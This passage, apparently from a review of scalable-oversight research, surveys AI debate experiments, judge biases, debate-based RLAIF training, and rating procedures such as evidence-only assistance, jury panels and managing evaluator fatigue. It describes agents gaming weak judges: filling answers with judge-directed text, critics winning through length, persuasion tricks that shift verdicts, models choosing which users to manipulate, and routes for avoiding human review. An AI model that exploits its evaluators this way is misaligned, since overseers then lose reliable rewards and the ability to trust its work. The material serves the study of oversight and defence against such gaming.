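| People who then discussed it together | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

For people judging alone, debate raised accuracy by 16 percentage points and corrected far more beliefs than it reversed. Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. However, the debate group started out less accurate than the consultancy group and finished only about 9 points ahead. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 90 people and the consultancy group about 80, so that lead could be due to chance.

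Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a different claim on the same topic as the debate they had read. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as those asked about the debated claim. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. It may, but this group's accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 13 percentage points below the other group's to 15 points above it, and 58.4% wasn't significantly better than guessing.

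People who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Among people who judged alone or in discussion groups, 61.3% of verdicts were right after the debate. When they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right. An evaluator could therefore act on confident verdicts and send the rest for further checks, although only about a quarter of verdicts reached a confidence of 85.

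### Are several judges better than one?

Voting gave the most accurate verdicts, and discussion added almost nothing. Much of the benefit of voting is arithmetic. If three judges are each right with probability *p* and make independent errors, their majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For *p* = 0.61, the formula gives about 0.66, close to what the groups achieved. Weighting votes by confidence gave the highest final accuracy, but those groups had started about 3 points higher, so the debate helped both kinds of vote equally. By the same formula, a group is less accurate than its members when *p* is below one half, so voting is useful only if the typical judge is already more accurate than chance.

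Carro and colleagues also formed panels of AI judges, using prompts to give some members a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting did not significantly improve accuracy. Requiring the panel to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels that started with a majority for the correct answer abandoned it during discussion. Panels of seven copies did no better than panels of three.

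The copies tended to conform. Even when they didn't have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Judges who were alone in being right had been more confident than judges who were alone in being wrong, but they changed their answer more often (26% compared with 18%). The researchers suggest that this could challenge the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute. But these judges weren't rewarded for exposing errors, as debaters would be, and the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically clear once the researchers accounted for confidence.

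Panels of seven judges, drawn from several models and given different personas, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. Judges in the minority on these panels switched to the majority view more often when they were wrong (28%) than when they were right (11%). The researchers varied models and personas together, so they can't tell which made the difference. It makes sense that copies of one model would gain little from discussion with each other.

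### Can presentation change the verdict?

Debate can improve verdicts on average and still leave judges open to persuasion unrelated to the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues measured this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), with 369 people and four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many earlier readers had blamed. The judges hadn't read the story, and the debaters could use only facts from it.

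In most of the debates, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, such as a tendency to trust longer or more technical-sounding arguments. They did this equally often for the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), enough to turn an even split among judges into about 59 to 41.

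Liu and colleagues tried four techniques, with estimated effects ranging from 7.1 to 11.1 points. No effect was statistically significant on its own, and the study was too small to show whether one technique worked better than another. Making arguments longer had the largest estimated effect, but the longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so part of that effect may have come from the added reason rather than the length.

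A typical attempt at persuasion would probably have a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues first showed each rewritten debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. The result is still a warning, since training reinforces whatever wins and so might select arguments in a similar way. But they told the models which techniques to use and didn't test whether models would learn them through training. Also, only one side in each debate used a technique. Two debaters trained together might both learn it, and the effects might then partly cancel.

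Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and only 41% when that debater spoke second. This gap is much larger than the effect of the rewriting, but the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story. Since there were four stories, the gap may partly be due to two of them being easier. The two figures average about 52%, barely better than choosing a suspect at random.

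Noticing the technique may help people resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to call it biased. People who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, such as motive, though this too is only a correlation.

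The studies by Carro and Liu therefore don't contradict each other. Carro and colleagues compared people's verdicts before and after a debate in which neither side was instructed to exploit their biases. Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without techniques that exploit judges' biases, but did not measure what judges would have decided without a debate. If an 8.6-point shift applied to Carro's debates and only the false side used the techniques, accuracy would fall from 57.6% to 49%, cancelling about half of the gain.

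### When do AI judges benefit?

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. Some judged with only the knowledge they already had. For others, the researchers wrote a general belief about the topic into the prompt, true half the time and false half the time. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes:

| Judge | With no assigned belief | With an assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
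| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

Debate did no better than consultancy when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. The score of a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read the debates.

One likely reason is that most of these models already knew the facts, so the debaters had little to tell them. In the hidden-text experiments, by contrast, the judge couldn't know the answer, and its accuracy started near chance. The assigned beliefs are another problem. The judge had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge that ignored a good argument may have been following the first instruction.

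*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used harder tasks: 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. A critic, played by the same model, could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and the answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. This was a fairer baseline than the earlier form of consultancy because the proposer never had to defend an answer it had not chosen.

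The researchers scored judges with a measure called macro-F1. For spotting incorrect answers, the F1 score is

F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m)

where *h* is the number of incorrect answers the judge rejects, *f* the number of correct answers it rejects, and *m* the number of incorrect answers it accepts. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for spotting correct answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

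| Proposer and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | How often the judge checked claims (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
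| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers cases where the judge reached the right verdict. In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better at recognising wrong answers than the judge was alone, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge mostly summarised what each side said. Because both problems occurred in the same two of the five pairings, the results don't show which matters more. The larger Qwen pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

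Most of the benefit came from the judge approving fewer wrong answers. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge's approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. Wrong approvals are the error to reduce if the verdict will be used as a reward, because approving a faulty patch teaches the agent to write more like it.

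Gemini 3 Flash was a judge in both studies, and its results suggest that the benefit of debate depends heavily on the task. It could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles itself, and debate helped it a great deal. On Carro's factual statements, it was right 93% of the time before the debate, and the gain wasn't significant. However, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues add a mathematics task and report that debate helps only judges above a certain level of capability. Such a threshold would also fit Gemma's decline, but not the gains of Carro's human judges, who were presumably further behind the debaters than any of the models. This may be because people and models fail in different ways.

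Rebuttals made almost no difference in these experiments. When Elasky and colleagues removed them from the pairings that had gained, the judge gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. One good objection was enough, which suggests that a patch evaluator could get most of the benefit from a reviewer who names a failing input once. The debaters in all these experiments exchanged ordinary arguments instead of using the recursive protocols from the previous section, which narrow a dispute to a single small claim. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine this ordinary format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

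### What happens when debate supplies the reward?

The experiments by Carro, Liu, Elasky and their colleagues all used models that hadn't been trained to win the debates. Training debaters to win is a harder test, because it rewards them for whatever sways the judge. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that training the debaters raised judge accuracy by 4 points, while training consultants brought no such improvement.

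*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested a more realistic case, in which a model learns to solve problems and a weaker model's verdicts are its only guide. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The same model, in a separate role, criticised them. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then gave eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. If *r* is the share of verdicts in the solver's favour, the rewards were

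solver: r

critic: 1 − r

In the RLAIF baseline, the judge saw only the solution. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in a third condition that rewarded correct answers directly.

The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when training rewarded true answers. Debate therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

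of the gap between the baseline and training on the truth. A 2-point improvement is modest, and the larger benefit came later. As baseline training continued, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. With debate, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer who lacks true answers can't see when a model has passed its peak, so a method that doesn't need stopping at the right moment is valuable.

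The baseline solver learned to fill its answers with text aimed at the judge rather than the problem. By 60% of the way through training, almost every answer contained such text. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The debate-trained solver didn't develop the same habits, though it still took shortcuts.

Slower learning may explain some of the delay. The researchers trained the debating model at a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep the two roles stable, and used only half of each batch to train it to solve problems. This could postpone exploitation as well as progress, but it less easily explains the higher peak.

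Debate also gave the critic a reason to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, restored the balance between the debaters. The researchers think debaters will learn to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them in some way. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

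The reward influenced the models' behavior much more than instructions did. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions but still learned to look for objections, because only a rejection earned a reward. Training could also override a harmful instruction. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, accuracy still recovered to about its usual peak. They consider this a mild test, since a model that has learned to mislead might be harder to correct than one that was only told to.

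Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with less encouraging results. According to a later paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, their solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and exploitation of the judge grew worse. Their model could already solve most of the problems at the start, and the later paper suggests that this is why they weakened it by limiting how long it could reason.

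Easy problems may also give a critic more reason to exaggerate. Suppose 95 of every 100 patches are sound. A critic that objects only to real faults can win at most 5 times, but it gains another 9 or 10 wins if it can persuade the judge to reject a tenth of the sound patches. If only 30 of every 100 patches are sound, as in the running example, honest criticism can win 70 times, and persuading the judge to reject a tenth of the sound ones adds only 3 wins. This could help explain why the two training experiments differ, though neither tested it.

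The strength of the judge also mattered. In the more successful experiment, the solver exploited the judge sooner when the judge couldn't reason before its verdict and had to keep its responses under 50 words. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped with this weaker judge, although it had made no difference with the stronger one. This fits what Elasky and colleagues found about rebuttals, since a judge that can check an objection itself has less need to hear the other side's answer. But the extra round also taught the solver to persuade more aggressively, so the better verdicts weren't a sign that the debaters had become more honest.

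Persuasion may also generalize better than problem-solving skill. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, learning to solve them carried over poorly to new ones, while learning to please the judge carried over better. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between problems, while each problem needs different mathematics. If so, a few exploitable cases in the training data could affect an agent's behavior everywhere.

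The researchers also used the true answers to train critics. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or reluctant to change its mind. An agent can therefore know whether an answer is right and still have trouble convincing a weaker judge.

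## How can rating procedures limit persuasion?

Developers can limit persuasion by changing how they collect verdicts, for example by controlling what evaluators see and in what order. Each change makes some kinds of persuasion harder, but most also withhold information that would help evaluators recognise honest work. In experiments, simple changes have rarely made verdicts more accurate overall, though accuracy did improve when evaluators saw an AI system's evidence but not its conclusion.

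### Recording a verdict first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. If evaluators record a verdict before reading an agent's explanation, the explanation can't anchor that verdict. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend this step for that reason and because it leaves a record for later review. Developers could then examine cases where an explanation turned a rejection into an approval.

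The first verdict can't simply be the reward, though, because the evaluator in the patch example would reject every patch. But if the final verdict is the reward, the agent can again benefit from persuading the evaluator.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies in which everyone recorded a view first. In one, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each of a question's two possible answers, read GPT-4's answer, gave new probabilities and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right (it was right 75% of the time). After their research they were more confident in its answer, even when it was wrong. Some participants could earn $15 for each correct answer, but this didn't prevent the problem.

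The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants may have treated support for any of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion. But some of the questions may have been hard to research. Ten people who searched the web without seeing an AI answer were right 73% of the time, about as often as everyone else. Recording a first view wasn't enough, and because all the participants did so, we can't tell from the study whether it helped.

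### One person talks, another rates

Kenton and colleagues, in *Alignment of Language Agents*, proposed having one person talk to the agent and another rate it. This protects the rating from influence that works only on the person in the conversation, such as flattery. Separating the roles would also have hindered the models that Williams and colleagues trained, which used notes about each user to decide whom to manipulate.

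But the second person may lack context. If the user asked for a patch that keeps an odd feature because customers rely on it, someone who sees only the patch may mark the feature down as a mistake. Reading the conversation would give them the context but also expose them to the agent's arguments, and an agent trained on their ratings would learn to write for them instead of the user. Kenton and colleagues proposed using a second person but didn't test the idea. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a related rule, that nobody should oversee work if they benefit from its approval.

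### Showing arguments for both answers

If evaluators see a case for each answer, the agent can't win just because nobody has mentioned the alternative. Recchia and colleagues tested this in their other study, where 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Those who had read both arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit. The arguments helped when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. The arguments also made people's probabilities less accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329, probably because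 people trusted the model less even though it was usually right.

This tradeoff may still be worthwhile when the verdict is used as a reward, because wrong approvals then do the most damage. It seems especially worthwhile for the patch-writing agent, since most of its patches are faulty.

Some participants reached the right answer by catching the model in a contradiction. That slightly supports Christiano's hope that questioning an AI system can expose deception. But the researchers warn that a more capable deceptive model might not contradict itself, and a model that sincerely holds a consistent but false view wouldn't either.

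In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people talking with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, answers were less accurate after longer conversations. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. The gap was larger in a repeat of the experiment, at 3.6 messages compared with 5.8.

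People may have used their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That would improve accuracy without anyone learning to spot the model's errors, and the benefit would shrink as models got better at the questions their evaluators could already answer. Harder questions could also have caused both the longer conversations and the mistakes. The pattern didn't appear in the reading comprehension task, so deference can't easily explain all of the original result.

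### Evidence without the conclusion

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of AI assistance help people check facts. Their team at Google DeepMind built a fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and judged whether a sentence was accurate. They showed different parts of this output to different groups of people. The main comparison used 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest.

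Showing only search results and quotations worked best, raising accuracy to 73.3%, a significant improvement over no assistance. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, people who saw its evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they over-relied on it and were right significantly less often than unassisted people. Showing the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. Showing a case for each verdict didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't help either. Participants in that group had at least twice as much text to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suggest that many may have ignored it.

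Requiring quotations or test results stops an agent from winning approval with confident assertions alone, but it also excludes good reasoning that can't be reduced to either. The fact-checker wasn't trying to win approval, but an agent trained on approval might still quote only the sources that favour its answer, or choose a lenient test. For patches, the evaluator or an independent program should therefore choose the tests.

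Length limits stop an agent from burying a weakness or seeming thorough by writing more. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides some support for this, since its word limits kept the critic from winning through length. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words to hold people's attention. But a limit can leave too little room to explain a subtle fault, and it gives an agent an excuse for omitting one. Developers could limit the length of the agent's argument and still let evaluators open the full test log.

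### When should an AI system do the rating?

The fact-checker can also replace human evaluators in some cases. Jain and colleagues ran it up to 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. If more than 62% of the runs agreed with that verdict, which was their measure of confidence, they kept it. Otherwise they used a majority vote of people.

| Who rates | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
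|---|---|
| People | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | 89.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its evidence | 91.3% |

The combination works because people were right 71.3% of the time on the 280 uncertain sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI. On the other sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results for, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Some of the people who saw the evidence had also practiced in earlier rounds.

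Jain and colleagues argue that a team of people and AI systems may be harder to exploit than either alone. If people review only the cases where the AI evaluator is unsure, the team provides just part of that protection, because an agent can avoid human review by making the evaluator confident in a wrong verdict. An agent trained on these verdicts might learn to do this. Developers could guard against it by having people check a random sample of the confident cases.

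Assistance can also stop helping as people improve. In a later round, unassisted people drawn from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Showing people only the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

Recchia and colleagues tried a different kind of assistant in their study with freelancers. Half of the participants received questions written by GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. For a translation into Lojban, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meanings of two similar verbs. This group was right 73% of the time, and the other group 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help. This kind of assistance makes the check less independent of the model being checked, since a model that fails to identify its own error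 may direct the evaluator to the wrong place.

### Do panels make persuasion harder?

An agent that has learned one evaluator's weaknesses may fail to persuade a panel. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes using juries of people to judge debates, as a partial remedy for the systematic judging errors that debaters can exploit. Juries help if their members have different blind spots, but can make errors worse if the members share them.

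If three evaluators make independent errors and are each right 60% of the time, the majority formula from the previous section shows that their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If a common bias means that each is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time, so voting amplifies the effect of the bias.

Average accuracy can hide questions that evaluators usually get wrong. Suppose each evaluator is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority of three independent evaluators is right 97.2% of the time on the first half and 21.6% on the second. That averages 59.4%, slightly worse than a single evaluator. A very large panel would get nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong. A debater who could steer every dispute towards questions like those in the second half could almost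 always get such a panel to accept a wrong answer.

People seem to share many errors. In the fact-checking study, individuals were 75.1% accurate, and voting raised accuracy to 80.6% with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. A vote among five people with fully independent errors would have reached about 90%, so some sentences were presumably hard for everyone. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list well-known distortions that could affect many evaluators in the same way, including anchoring and stopping the search for a better answer too early. Weighting votes by confidence, as Carro and colleagues did, doesn't help when everyone is confidently wrong for the same reason.

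Panels of AI evaluators have a more serious version of the problem. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much the errors of a panel vary, which implies that *K* judges with an average error correlation of ρ are worth only

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made of copies of one Qwen3 model on one benchmark. At 0.95, three judges are worth about 1.03. Juries from different model families also did worse than independence would predict. In the *SLMJury* experiments, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%.

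Models often learn from much of the same data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) lists shared training data and model families among the sources of dependence between AI judges. Ten approvals from similar models may therefore be little more convincing than one.

A developer could test evaluators on work with known faults and choose a panel of people who miss different ones. But this works only for the kinds of fault in the test, and an agent may find another kind that the whole panel misses. A panel also takes several people's time for each verdict.

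### Replacing the contest with joint clarification

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps two AI advisers but has them collaborate rather than compete. The advisers start with different answers. In each round they look for the crux, the specific claim or step that explains their disagreement, and each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. After at most five rounds, a weaker model reads the discussion and decides.

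This means advisers don't have to defend answers they no longer believe. In the patch example, two reviewers might find that they disagree only about how the program handles an empty file, and the evaluator could then test that one case.

Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which one adviser was right and the other wrong. These are the average accuracies with two weak judges:

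| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Each adviser argues separately | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Always trusting the more accurate adviser | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Disagreement resolution did better than debate with both pairs. With the first pair, though, the judge did slightly better when the advisers argued separately, and would have done better still by trusting Claude every time. The advantage over debate held only for weak judges, and debate did about three percentage points better with stronger ones.

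The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had little influence on the result. The advisers nearly always agreed, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. More than a third of those answers were wrong, an outcome that Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. An agent that persuades the other adviser can therefore win the verdict without separately persuading the judge, which no longer receives an objection.

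Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are broadly honest, and they didn't use the method for training. If developers rewarded both advisers whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, they would gain by agreeing on whatever the judge was likely to accept. Irving and colleagues chose competition for debate partly to avoid this. Joint clarification therefore seems more useful for finding what an evaluator should check than for supplying a reward.

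### When evaluators get tired

All these procedures depend on evaluators who pay attention. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents wears down that attention, because people have to read long records of an agent's actions and approve one request after another. A tired evaluator may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If developers train on that approval, the agent learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful checking less likely next time.

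Suppose an alert evaluator approves 10% of faulty patches that come with a slick summary, and a tired one approves 50%. If evaluators are tired for half of their working time, they approve 30% of these patches on average. The agent then gets three times as much reward for these patches as it would from alert evaluators, even though it does not know who is tired.

Giving evaluators breaks and rotating them between tasks could reduce the problem. Developers could also plant known errors in the work, such as a faulty patch. If an evaluator approves one, the developer could give them a rest and leave their recent verdicts out of training. These measures take time and leave fewer ratings for training. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that tracking how quickly people review work, or how often they disagree with the agent, is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could misuse.

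The paper argues from earlier research and doesn't test the whole cycle. The fact-checking study found that people improved with practice, so oversight doesn't always make evaluators worse. But participants in that round worked for only an hour or two at a time, and no agent was learning from their verdicts. A more direct test would follow evaluators through long shifts while an agent was being trained on their approval, and check whether its summaries became easier to skim as the evaluators' error rate rose.
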